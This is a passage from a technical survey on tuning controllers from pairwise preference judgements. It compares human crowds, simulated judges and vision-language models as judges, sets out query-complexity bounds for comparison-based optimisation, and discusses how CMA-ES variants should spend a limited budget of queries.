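Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this question directly in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, using a reward learned from comparisons. A perfect simulated judge made the comparisons in one version, and 50 people voted on each pair in the other. A majority of 50 should make fewer careless mistakes than the single user for whom most controllers are tuned.

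In the first round, both judges saw the same pairs. Their answers matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The crowd often gave ties and the simulated judge never did, which explains some of the mismatch. The crowd's answers led to better policies on all three tasks after that round. For walking, the policy trained on the crowd's answers earned 87% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 69% for the simulated judge. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to the crowd's ties, which fits the result with ties in *B-Pref*.

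Later the order reversed. After the tenth and last round of questions, the crowd's policy for standing earned 61% of the reference return and the simulated judge's policy earned 96%. The gaps were smaller for walking (80% against 91%) and running (53% against 60%). Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide the walker once its behaviour resembles the target. A logistic model of the judge would predict this, but agreement within the crowd rose during training, from about 0.1 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may have come to agree on a goal that differs from the formula used to compute the returns. The gait that the crowd taught as walking was a run, with both feet off the ground at times.

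An answer that disagrees with the formula is therefore not always a mistake. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert-designed reward, but RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 answers. On other tasks, with simulated answers, its performance had deteriorated badly at an error rate of 30%. The students' disagreements were probably not random, and may have clustered on close pairs or reflected a different idea of a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues say that the gap between the *B-Pref* errors and real human errors needs further study.

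The most recent comparison covers more tasks. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked offline, which means that they trained policies from recorded data without new runs. For each dataset they took ten labelled pairs, used a video model to label thousands more, learned a reward from all the labels and trained a policy on it. They did this with scripted labels and again with human ones. They also trained policies with every reward set to zero, which shows how far the recorded data alone can take the method:

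| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, replay data | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
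| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

On average, human labels kept 87% of the improvement that scripted labels brought over zero reward. The drop came entirely from the two walker datasets, and the other five did slightly better on average with human labels than with scripted ones. On the walker with medium and expert data, human labels did worse than zero reward, although the spreads across five seeds overlap. Half of that dataset comes from an expert controller, so it already leads to good walking and labels can add little.

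Luu and colleagues left an eighth dataset out of this comparison because scripted labels were ineffective on it, even in large numbers and with other methods. They used only human labels for that dataset, and their method scored 91.1, slightly more than training on the true reward did. So human labels can sometimes work better than scripted ones.

This is encouraging for methods that learn a reward, but Luu and colleagues did not test direct search. Their labels were for pairs of segments from a fixed collection that included both good and mediocre behaviour. In a direct search, the judge compares controllers the search has just proposed, and these become more alike as it converges. The people who tuned the depth camera steered a direct search, but that demonstration had no simulated judge to compare them with.

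Results with people also depend on who answers and how researchers ask them. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, warns that when human labels replace scripted ones, final performance can vary significantly with the experimental set-up and the number of annotators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used perfect simulated answers in its main experiments and then tried crowd labels. It explains difficulties with the crowd labels by noting that they may mix different preferences, which a model of a single judge cannot represent.

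### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can compare two runs without a reward formula, because the experimenter only has to describe the task in a sentence such as "open the door". The cheapest versions are embedding models, which turn images and text into vectors in a shared space. The judge scores a run by adding up how closely each video frame matches the sentence:

score(τ) = Σ cos(vector of the sentence, vector of frame t)

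and picks the run with the higher score.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues developed two methods that use an embedding model as a judge to reduce how many answers they need from a more reliable oracle, such as a person: PrefVLM, in *Preference VLM* (2025), and ROVED, in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026). Both apply the filter from RIME to the embedding model's answers. They keep the answers that agree with the current reward model, reverse those that strongly contradict it, and send some of the uncertain pairs to the oracle. They also use the oracle's answers to retrain small layers that they add to the embedding model.

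On five simulated robot-arm tasks, PrefVLM needed 1,000 answers from the reliable oracle to match PEBBLE with 2,000. It needed only 500 when it started from an embedding model already adapted to a related task. On eight tasks, ROVED used 50–80% fewer of these answers than PEBBLE, and 75–90% fewer with an adapted model. Without the reliable oracle, the embedding models failed to train useful policies in either study, and filtering their answers did not fix this in the PrefVLM experiments.

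The error rate of a visual judge can vary greatly between tasks. The video model of Luu and colleagues copies preferences from labelled clips to clips that look similar. Its labels matched the scripted ones on 98.8% of pairs for one walker dataset but on only 67.0% for sweeping an object into a hole. The sweeping policy still succeeded 57.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% when scripted labels replaced all of the video model's. The accuracy of a judge's answers is therefore a poor guide to how well the resulting controller performs, as Metcalf and colleagues also found with their crowd.

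Large vision-language models answer more accurately than embedding models but take longer. In the ROVED experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, took about five seconds per question, while the embedding model took less than 0.009 seconds. For 20,000 questions, that is about 28 hours for Gemini and under three minutes for the embedding model. With Gemini as the reliable oracle, ROVED matched or beat a method that sent Gemini every question, using half as many queries. *PrefCLM* uses several language models together as judges and reports results that match or exceed those of scripted judges tuned by experts.

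ROVED's savings in oracle answers do not account for the answers used to set up the comparison. To choose the number of answers for each task, Ghosh and colleagues ran PEBBLE with budgets from 1,000 to 30,000 answers and looked for the smallest that gave a success rate above 50%. With a simulated oracle, these trial runs take only computing time, but without one, a person would have to answer every question in them.

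## How many comparisons are needed in principle?

Counting gives a lower limit that holds for any search method. Suppose a controller has 12 parameters and the search has to locate the best value of each to within a tenth of its range. The ranges then divide into 10¹² cells, and the search must be able to end in any of them. T answers can form at most 2ᵀ different sequences, so T has to be at least

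12 · log₂10 ≈ 39.9

which means 40 answers. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* uses the same count to prove that no fixed number of answers can pin down a gradient of unlimited size. If every cell is equally likely to hold the optimum, a search with 39 answers ends in the right one at most 55% of the time.

A judge who makes mistakes conveys less. If each answer is right with probability a, it carries at most

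1 + a·log₂a + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)

bits. At 70% accuracy that is about 0.12 bits, which raises the minimum to about 340 answers. Accepting a 5% risk of ending in the wrong cell lowers it only to about 320.

These figures assume that only the parameters' ranges are known, that the judge's errors are independent, and that she is equally accurate on every pair. If earlier tuning had already halved each range, the error-free minimum would fall from 40 to 28. If only three of the 12 parameters affected the cost, it would fall to 10. The count also assumes that each question can split the remaining possibilities into equally likely halves, which a comparison of two controllers rarely does.

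The search also needs a minimum number of rollouts. However many comparisons the judge makes among n rollouts, she can reveal no more about their utilities than their ranking, and there are n! possible rankings. Fourteen rollouts have about 8.7 × 10¹⁰ rankings, too few to cover 10¹² cells, so the search needs at least 15.

### Why near-ties are expensive

The assumption of equal accuracy is the least realistic. In the scalar example, a Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1 prefers K = −0.2 to K = 0 with probability 0.70, but she prefers K = −0.4 to K = −0.5 with probability only 0.51. If m is her margin on a pair, Hoeffding's bound puts the chance that a majority of N answers is wrong at no more than exp(−2Nm²). Being 95% sure therefore takes

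N = ln(20) / (2m²)

answers, which is 36 for the easy pair and about 13,000 for the hard one. The bound is cautious, and the true figures are 15 and about 5,900, but the hard pair still needs nearly 400 times as many answers. One answer about it carries roughly 0.0003 bits.

The search would have to know the margin in advance to use either figure. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) avoids this requirement by repeating a question until the result is statistically clear. The guarantee for its stopping rule allows up to about 100 answers for the easy pair and 105,000 for the hard one.

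Telling −0.4 from −0.5 matters little, though, because their costs differ by less than 1%. For a small difference Δ, the formula gives N ≈ 24β²/Δ², so halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of answers needed. Hoeffding's bound gives about 85 answers for telling the best controller from one whose cost is 10% higher, and about 330 for one whose cost is 5% higher. The number of comparisons therefore depends largely on the engineer's tolerance, and a search that tries to settle every near-tie uses most of its answers on the differences that matter least.

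Wider symmetric probes can reduce the number of comparisons needed. For a search at K = −0.45, comparing −0.4 with −0.5 would take the 13,000 answers, but comparing −0.25 with −0.65 takes about 1,500, because their costs differ by three times as much. Even wider probes can mislead the search. For example, the judge prefers −0.85 to −0.05, which points away from the optimum.

### Convex costs

Jamieson and colleagues worked out how these difficulties add up over a whole search. They assume that the cost is strongly convex and that its gradient changes at a limited rate, so the cost is a bowl that is nowhere too flat or too sharply curved. The judge is right with probability at least

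1/2 + min(p₀, μ·|Δ|^q)

where p₀ and μ are positive constants. If q = 0, the margin is the same for every pair. If q = 1, it shrinks in proportion to the difference in cost, as it does under the Bradley–Terry and probit models.

With a fixed margin, each halving of the excess cost takes at least a number of extra answers proportional to d, so reducing the excess cost to ε takes at least order d·log(1/ε) answers. The proof is a version of the counting argument, with a possible optimum at every point of a grid and a lower bound on the number of noisy answers needed to tell the points apart. The method that Jamieson and colleagues propose comes close to this limit, using order d·log²(1/ε) answers.

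With q = 1, the minimum rises to order d/ε² comparisons. Near the optimum, costs differ by about ε, so each answer gives information of order ε², while the search still needs information proportional to d. Their method needs order d³/ε² comparisons, so for 12 parameters the number known to be sufficient is 144 times the number known to be necessary, ignoring constant factors.

The method picks one parameter at random, searches along it, and repeats. It compares more than two points on the line to avoid getting stuck on a near-tie, since three equally spaced points can never all tie in a strongly convex cost. For example, the judge can hardly separate a gain of −0.6 from −0.2, but she prefers −0.6 to 0.2 about 95% of the time, which shows that the minimum lies to the left of 0.2.

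The lower limit for q = 1 assumes that the search queries only a small region around the possible optima. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, point out that it does not directly apply to a search that may query anywhere. If the cost were exactly quadratic, comparing two settings spaced widely enough around the current one could make the difference in cost arbitrarily large. Real controllers allow less spacing, since a distant setting may be unstable or unsafe to run.

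Richtárik and Mahran drop strong convexity and assume only that the cost is convex with curvature at most L. Their judge makes no errors, and they need no link function. If the search starts within distance R of an optimum and has to reach an excess cost of ε, the difficulty of the task is A = LR²/ε, and their method takes at most order

√A · [d·log(2dA) + log²(2A)]

comparisons. Earlier methods needed order dA or d², again ignoring logarithms. For d = 12 and A = 100, which means reducing the excess to 2% of the largest value it could have had at the start, dA is 1,200, d² is 144 and d√A is 120. These numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so they compare rates and do not predict budgets.

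The usual way to get √A instead of A is to take steps that depend on the length of the gradient, which comparisons cannot reveal. The new method uses only its direction. In each round it:

1. estimates the direction of steepest descent from comparisons;
2. searches along that direction for the lowest point;
3. searches the plane that contains the starting point, the new point and the sum of all gradient directions so far.

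With exact searches, the excess after n rounds is at most 2LR²/n², so 15 rounds are enough when A = 100. Richtárik and Mahran note that Long Tails, an automated research system, listed a method of nearly the same order at about the same time.

If the judge has a known fixed margin p, repeating each comparison on the order of 1/p² times, up to logarithmic factors, and taking the majority vote preserves this rate. Theorists call optimisation from noisy comparisons dueling optimisation. An earlier method for this setting, published by Saha, Koren and Mansour in 2021, needed on the order of dA/p² comparisons. Their later *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* allows the margin to vanish at ties without assuming a known link function. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues list its bound for a Bradley–Terry judge as order d³/ε⁴.

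Scheinberg and Xiong do without a cost function. They assume that the settings at least as good as any given one form a convex set, and that the boundaries of these sets are suitably smooth. They measure a setting's gap as the shortest distance from the best setting to any that the judge finds equally good as the current one. In the scalar example, K = −0.2 ties with about −0.64, and the nearer of the two is 0.2 from the optimum, so the gap is 0.2. To reduce this gap to ε from a starting distance D, their method needs on the order of dD²/ε² error-free comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The measure suits preferences that have no natural units, but a small gap in the parameters can still mean a large difference in behaviour.

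### Costs that are not convex

When the cost of a controller is not convex in its parameters, as is often the case, most theorems guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is nearly zero. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues prove that their accept-or-reject search needs on the order of k/(p²ε²) comparisons to reduce the average gradient length to ε, where p is a fixed margin and k is the number of directions that affect the cost. They assume limited curvature but no link function.

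Their constants make it possible to put numbers on this. If the starting cost exceeds the minimum by D, the gradient there is at most √(2LD). With the best constant step size, reducing the average gradient to a tenth of that value takes at most

(π/2) · 100 · k/p²

answers. With k = 12 and a judge who is right 70% of the time, that is about 47,000. It falls to 12,000 if only three directions matter, and to 7,500 if all 12 matter but the judge never errs. These are worst-case guarantees, and a search may do much better on a particular controller. Choosing the best step size also requires values for L, D and k that nobody tuning from comparisons is likely to have.

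If the margin shrinks with the difference in cost, the bound becomes k²/ε⁴, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many votes instead of four. Near a stationary point, the search takes steps of order ε/k, which change the cost by only about ε²/k, so each step needs order k/ε² votes. The theorem behind this bound requires confidence scores that are usually close to zero on near-ties, which a Bradley–Terry judge who can only say yes or no does not provide. If her yes-or-no answers replace the scores in the proof, the number of votes per step is squared and the total becomes k³/ε⁶.

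*First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* does slightly better with plain answers by pooling single comparisons in many directions, which avoids having to resolve near-ties. It assumes limited curvature and a smooth link function. Because the link function is unknown, the method can estimate the gradient only up to a constant factor. Estimating this scaled gradient to within ε takes order d²/ε⁴ answers, or d²/ε³ if the curvature also changes smoothly, and the paper proves that no comparison method can improve on either order. Reaching a stationary point takes order d²/ε⁶ answers, or d²/ε⁵ with smoothly changing curvature. If the judge makes no errors, order d·log(d/ε) answers are enough to estimate the gradient's direction to within ε.

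Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons*, also assume a judge who never errs. Their method estimates curvature by comparing the directions of the gradient at nearby points. It needs on the order of d²/ε^1.5 comparisons, up to logarithms, when both gradient and curvature change smoothly, while simple random search needs on the order of d/ε². Ignoring constants, their method needs fewer comparisons only when ε is below 1/d², or about 0.007 for 12 parameters. They leave Bradley–Terry noise as an open problem.

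### When scores would help

Comparisons are often nearly as good as numerical scores. With an error-free judge and a smooth convex cost, the method of Richtárik and Mahran matches the best possible search with exact costs, up to logarithmic factors, as long as A is between 32 and d². No comparison method could improve on it by more than those factors in that range, because any comparison can be worked out from the two exact costs. Noisy scores have no large advantage either. For strongly convex costs, Jamieson and colleagues show that the error falls as 1/√T with either noisy scores or Bradley–Terry answers. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* finds the same match between scores and comparisons for estimating a gradient.

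The agreement can break down if the two runs share the same disturbances, as they can in simulation. The noise in the two scores then largely cancels when the settings are close, but the judge's own error remains. Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons*, quantify this for costs that may be nonconvex and have kinks, but never change abruptly with a small change in θ. Even when the link function is known, the guarantee for their comparison method is worse by a factor of d/r² than the best guarantee for scores from runs with shared disturbances, where r is the largest cost difference between settings the search compares, divided by β. They also prove that some dependence on d² is unavoidable when the judge's noise dominates.

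The method estimates the difference in cost between two runs by asking a single judge to compare them repeatedly until the answer changes. If the judge picks the same run three times and then the other, the estimated difference is β·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 1.83β in favour of the first. For a Bradley–Terry judge, these estimates are correct on average. A near-tie typically takes about three answers, but the estimate then has a standard deviation of about 1.5β. With β = 1, detecting the difference of 0.04 between K = −0.4 and K = −0.5 would therefore take thousands of repetitions.

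Very unequal pairs are also wasteful, because a judge who always gives the same answer reveals little about the size of the difference. Chayti and colleagues find that the best trade-off for a Bradley–Terry judge is a largest difference of about 1.5β, at which the judge is right 82% of the time.

When a system has to keep running during the search, as the heating in an occupied building does, it matters how poor each tried setting is. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the excess cost of every setting tried, and it allows the cost function to change from one round to the next. It assumes convexity and a known slope of the link function at zero. The second assumption is demanding because comparisons alone cannot reveal the slope. Over T rounds, the total excess over the best fixed setting grows as T^(3/4), so halving the average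 excess takes 16 times as many rounds. With either strong convexity or smoothness, the exponent is about 2/3 and the factor falls to eight. With both, the exponent is about 1/2 and the factor is four.

The assumptions and orders are easier to compare side by side. Logarithms and constants are omitted, and a dash means that the result needs no link function:

| Result | Cost | Judge | Link | Comparisons | Meaning of ε |
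|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamieson and colleagues | strongly convex, smooth | margin shrinks at ties | unknown | d³/ε² | excess cost |
| Richtárik and Mahran | convex, smooth | error-free | – | d/√ε | excess cost |
| Scheinberg and Xiong | convex preferences | error-free | – | d/ε² | distance in θ |
| El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues | smooth | fixed margin p | – | k/(p²ε²) | gradient |
| *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* | smooth | margin shrinks at ties | unknown | d²/ε⁶ | scaled gradient |
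| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | smooth, including curvature | error-free | – | d²/ε^1.5 | gradient |
| Lu and colleagues | convex, changing | margin shrinks at ties | slope known | 1/ε⁴ for fixed d | average excess cost |

More comparisons do not always help. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* gives an example with one parameter z and two equally likely operating conditions. In one version, the cost is 3z under the first condition and −z under the second, so the mean cost is z and z should be reduced. In the other version, the costs are z and −3z, so z should be increased. An error-free judge who compares two settings under the same condition gives identical answers in both versions, so no number of comparisons reveals whether to increase or reduce z. A Bradley–Terry judge's mistakes would reveal it, because their frequency depends on the size of the cost difference.

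### What a stationary controller is worth

A stationary controller can still be very bad. If a walking robot falls over at once, and slight changes to its gains don't alter the fall, the cost function is flat there and the controller is stationary. Only an assumption such as convexity rules this out. The size of the gradient also depends on the units of the parameters, so expressing a gain in different units can move the gradient above or below the threshold ε.

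Most of these theorems also don't identify which controller is stationary. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues bound the average gradient over all the settings visited, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues guarantee only that one of the settings queried is stationary. Even a judge who makes no errors can't confirm which one, because doubling the cost function would double every gradient without changing her answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest returning the setting that wins the comparisons, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee a small gradient.

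For a Bradley–Terry judge, *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* defines a setting as stationary if the probability that the judge prefers a nearby setting does not rise quickly above one half in any direction. The judge's answers can test this, but whether a setting is stationary then depends on the judge. At K = −0.2, the slope of J is 2.5, and the scaled gradient is this slope divided by 4β, which gives 0.62 for a judge with β = 1 and 0.062 for one with β = 10. With a threshold of 0.1, the controller is stationary for the second judge but not for the first.

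The smoothness assumption also needs care. In the scalar example, J tends to infinity as K approaches 0.95, where the error grows too fast for its discounted cost to stay finite. No single limit L on the curvature therefore holds for all gains below 0.95. Such a limit does exist if the search keeps K in a range that stops short of 0.95, but someone must know that range before the first comparison.

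## How should a limited number of queries be spent?

Tuning takes runs of the system, judgements and the judge's time, and a plan that saves one of these can waste another. One example is SortCMA, Keselman and colleagues' method, which sorts each CMA-ES batch by pairwise choices. Their navigation experiment tuned 12 parameters of a simulated robot moving through a crowd of pedestrians, and each search used 165 trajectories. With the default batch of 11 for 12 parameters, that makes 15 generations. Eleven candidates have about 39.9 million possible orders, and 25 answers can distinguish only 33.6 million, so no sorting method can guarantee to finish in fewer than 26 comparisons. Fifteen generations therefore take about 390 judgements, and choosing among the 15 winners takes another 14.

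The table compares this with other ways to use a similar number of runs. It assumes that each trajectory lasts 20 seconds and that the judge watches both clips for every pairwise comparison, but watches each clip only once when she ranks several together.

| Plan | Runs | Judgements | Robot time | Watching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortCMA, 15 generations of 11 | 165 | 390 comparisons | 55 min | 260 min |
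| Accept-or-reject | 165 | 164 comparisons | 55 min | 109 min |
| Paired rule | 164 | 82 comparisons | 55 min | 55 min |
| 30 rankings of four | 120 | 30 rankings | 40 min | 40 min |

Playing two clips side by side would halve the watching time for the first three plans, and still images can be judged at a glance. When the runs are simulated, judging limits the number of queries more than computing does. The few hundred comparisons that Krupa and colleagues drew from 50 runs needed little machine time but could take a person hours. In the setting of Theiner and colleagues, each query needs a physical experiment with the person present, so reusing recordings saves nothing.

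### Learning a preference or showing good candidates

Dennler and colleagues tested the last plan in simulation. Each of 100 simulated users had a random preference vector ω and gave 30 rankings of four candidates each, with Bradley–Terry errors. They compared queries chosen for information gain, queries from plain CMA-ES, and queries from CMA-ES-IG, which clusters the CMA-ES samples to keep the candidates apart. All three methods updated the same kind of Bayesian belief about ω, so the experiment compares only how they choose queries.

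Regret here is that of the candidate the estimated ω picks, and alignment is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true ω. Both are averages over the whole sequence of 30 rankings:

| Features | Regret: information gain | Regret: CMA-ES | Regret: CMA-ES-IG | Alignment: information gain | Alignment: CMA-ES | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.157 | 0.265 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
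| 8 | 0.332 | 0.413 | 0.492 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 1.243 | 0.995 | 0.759 | 0.606 | 0.692 | 0.718 |
| 32 | 2.115 | 1.876 | 1.453 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.517 |

Information gain performed significantly better than CMA-ES-IG with 4 and 8 features, but significantly worse with 16 and 32. CMA-ES-IG also performed significantly better than plain CMA-ES with 32 features.

No method learned the 32-feature preference well. Thirty rankings of four items carry at most 138 bits, which is 34 bits per weight with 4 features but 4.3 with 32. Choosing the most informative query also becomes a hard optimisation problem. This took 0.4 seconds with 4 features and 6.3 seconds with 32, compared with about 0.005 seconds for CMA-ES-IG. Imperfect solutions to this problem may explain part of the decline.

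If ω and the features both lie in a ball of radius one, as Dennler and colleagues describe, regret can't exceed 2, so the regret value of 2.115 must be on some larger scale. Regret comparisons within a row should still hold, but alignment is a safer measure for comparing rows. The figures are averages over all 30 rankings, so they favour a method that learns quickly over one that ends up slightly better.

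Dennler and colleagues also simulated four design tasks, each with four features: landing a spacecraft, driving on a highway, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. The features came from a random neural network, a trained autoencoder, hand-picked settings and a compressed speech model, respectively. Average regret was much lower than in the first experiment:

| Task | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
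|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| Driving | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Robot face | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Robot voice | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.082 |

They conclude that CMA-ES-IG is at most 0.03 worse than its rivals on any task. This holds for the average over the four tasks, where its regret is 0.037 against 0.014 for information gain, but not for the voices, where its regret is nearly five times as high.

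CMA-ES-IG still showed users better candidates than the other methods at all four feature counts and in all four tasks. So the choice depends on whether the quality of the candidates matters during the search. If there are only a few features, information gain is the better choice for someone who watches clips and wants a good controller at the end. CMA-ES-IG is better suited to people who have to wear the exoskeleton or live in the building during the search, because they experience every candidate and may give up if the candidates don't improve.

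### Flipped answers and the final choice

Keselman and colleagues tested SortCMA on four standard test functions, using a judge that was wrong with the same probability on every pair. The search still converged at an exponential rate, in high dimensions and over a wide range of error rates. The largest errors often came from the final choice among the winners of each generation.

Suppose there are 15 winners and the judge errs 10% of the time. In a knockout tournament, the best candidate may need four wins, which it gets with probability 0.66. If the judge instead compares the winners one after another and keeps the better each time, the best candidate is chosen with probability 0.23 if it comes first and 0.90 if it comes last. Later winners are usually better, so it makes sense to compare them in the order the search produced them. Keselman and colleagues suggest asking each question several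 times when choosing among the winners. Asking five times per pair in the knockout tournament raises the best candidate's chance of winning to about 0.97 and takes 56 extra answers.

The fixed error rate exaggerates the problem, though, because a Bradley–Terry judge would mostly confuse winners of similar quality, where picking the wrong one makes little difference. The extra answers are still worth collecting as a precaution, because nothing after the final choice can correct a mistake in it.

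### Repeats or new candidates?

Repeating every question during the search is a different matter. Richtárik and Mahran calculate how many repeats make all N majority votes correct with probability 1 − δ. If each answer is right with probability p, the number is the smallest odd integer that is at least

ln(N/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²)

With 390 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and a judge who is right 70% of the time, each comparison is repeated 113 times, for a total of about 44,000 answers. If the judge is right 90% of the time, each comparison is still repeated 29 times. An evolution strategy doesn't need these repeats, because a later generation can correct a bad ranking.

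*First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* distinguishes randomness in the conditions of a run, such as the wind, from the judge's own errors. Asking the judge again about the same two recordings uses no new runs, but it can correct only the judge's errors. If one controller had favorable wind, correcting for that requires running the system again.

Wang and Lu (2026) argue against rerunning candidates when the budget is fixed, in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*. Running each candidate five times leaves a fifth of the generations, and CMA-ES needs many generations to adapt its step size and the shape of its sampling distribution. SortCMA's 165 trajectories would cover three generations. Most of the runs would also go toward distinguishing candidates that perform almost equally well.

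Their alternative is to run each candidate about once and give it the average of the weights it would receive over all the rankings that the noise makes plausible. In the earlier example with six candidates, the best two had weights of 0.64 and 0.28. If the judge can't tell them apart and answers at random, the mean moves to a point with a cost of 3.70 or 4.93, an average of 4.32. Giving both the average weight, 0.46, leads to a cost of 4.28. The gain in one step is small, but Wang and Lu prove that it grows with the curvature of the cost and the scatter of the possible moves.

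The method was tested on 30 noisy functions in 10, 20 and 40 dimensions and on six applied tasks. It switches back to ordinary CMA-ES when a short test shows that the rankings are reliable. It beat CMA-ES with five runs per candidate in 79% of pairings and CMA-ES with ten runs in 86%, but it beat plain CMA-ES in only 54%. On a linear control task, it won all 50 trials against CMA-ES with ten runs per candidate and 31 of 50 against plain CMA-ES. So most of the benefit came from not repeating runs, and the softened weights added a little.

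In *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation*, Halim, Singh and Ray (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. Their version of CMA-ES runs each of 20 candidates three times, then reruns only those that a statistical test can't separate from the leading half. If more than half of the candidates remain tied, it raises the budget by 20% for the next generation. On 100 test problems, including many in which the noise varied across the search space, it outperformed recent methods that enlarge the population, slow the updates or rerun every candidate.

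The budgets probably explain much of the disagreement. Halim and colleagues allowed 10,000 runs per parameter, whereas Wang and Lu allowed between 100 and 500. SortCMA's navigation search had about 14. With only 165 runs, the method of Halim and colleagues would finish at most two generations. The number of queries a person can answer is therefore much closer to the budgets at which repeating evaluations did worse, although both studies used noisy scores rather than comparisons.

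It may also help to measure close candidates for longer the first time, instead of returning to them later. Martin and Collins tune exoskeletons, whose wearers need minutes to settle after every change. Their method, AS-CMA, sets the measurement time for each candidate in advance, from 0.5 to 5.5 minutes, by estimating how much its cost differs from that of its nearest neighbour. The time is meant to be long enough to rank the two correctly in about 90% of cases. Measurements were short at first and longer later. On four simulated problems, AS-CMA came within 5% of the minimum cost 24–65% faster than CMA-ES with the best fixed measurement time for each problem. Another method, which returned to earlier candidates, was 13% faster than AS-CMA on the simplest problem but took about four to seven times as long on the others.

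When a judge compares trajectories, showing her longer clips is a risky substitute for taking longer measurements, because it can change her preference as well as make it clearer. In the ten-step example, a perfect judge reversed her preference when the runs lasted 12 steps. Asking more questions about close pairs avoids this risk. Repeating a few questions is useful in any case, because it shows how reliable the judge is. If she errs independently 10% of the time, two answers to the same question will disagree 18% of the time, compared with 42% if she errs 30% of the time.

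### How large should each batch be?

A fixed number of runs can make many small generations or a few large ones. Larger batches need more comparisons per run, because each candidate has to find its place among more rivals:

| Candidates per generation | Generations from 165 runs | Comparisons per generation | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | at least 7 | 231 |
| 11 | 15 | at least 26 | 390 |
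| 33 | 5 | at least 123 | 615 |

Large populations average out noise because many candidates sample the same region. Halim and colleagues review theory that supports this for round and quadratic cost functions, and a 2023 study which found that the advantage depends on a steep, symmetric cost function and constant noise. Nobody seems to have compared population sizes using a number of queries that a person could manage. The default population size is a reasonable place to start, but the results in the table support a smaller one if the judge's time is scarcer than the robot's.

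The judge can also skip part of the sorting. With 11 candidates, the best five receive weights of 0.43, 0.26, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.04 in the update of the mean, and the rest receive none. Finding the best five in order could take as few as 16 comparisons instead of 26, which would save up to 150 over the run. However, CMA-ES could then no longer use the order of the worst candidates to narrow its cloud. Repeating a comparison is most useful at the top of the ranking, because swapping the first two candidates shifts 0.17 of the weight, while swapping the fifth and sixth shifts 0.04.

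Sorting loses little by not asking about every pair. Maystre and Grossglauser use a theorem that, for Bradley–Terry judges, Quicksort puts any two items in the right order exactly as often as a direct comparison would, even if the judge never compares them. Asking about all 55 pairs among 11 candidates would therefore help only in the way that repeating questions does. They found that sorting the whole list several times and combining the results worked as well as much more elaborate ways of choosing questions.

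Ranking a few candidates at once saves time because the judge sees each clip only once. Sorting four candidates by pairs takes up to five comparisons, or ten viewings instead of four. But ranking requires her to keep all the candidates in mind, and Dennler and colleagues reduced the number per ranking from four to three when they switched to real people. A batch of 11 is too many to rank from memory, so a sensible compromise is for her to rank small groups, then merge the rankings with pairwise questions.

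The initial step size, α, matters more in a short search than in a long one. With Hansen's default settings for 12 parameters and 11 candidates, α can fall by at most 19% per generation. If it starts ten times too large, correcting it takes at least 11 of the search's 15 generations. If it starts too small, the candidates look the same and the judge's answers are mostly noise. Keselman and colleagues started at 0.1 for navigation and 0.2 for the camera, while Martin and Collins used 0.3 after scaling every parameter to between 0 and 1. One precaution is to show the judge a few pairs of candidates drawn at the initial step size before the search begins, and to increase it if she can't tell them apart.

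### Using old answers again

CMA-ES discards a ranking once it has updated the mean, the step size and the cloud. A method that fits one model to all the answers can get more out of each, and can also choose its questions better. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Their method works in batches:

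1. It runs pairs of controllers without asking anything, until the pairs together would add enough information about the weights.
2. It picks the most informative pair, adds it to the list of questions, and repeats this until the list holds as much information as asking about every pair once.
3. It sends the whole list to the judge and refits the weights to all the answers so far.

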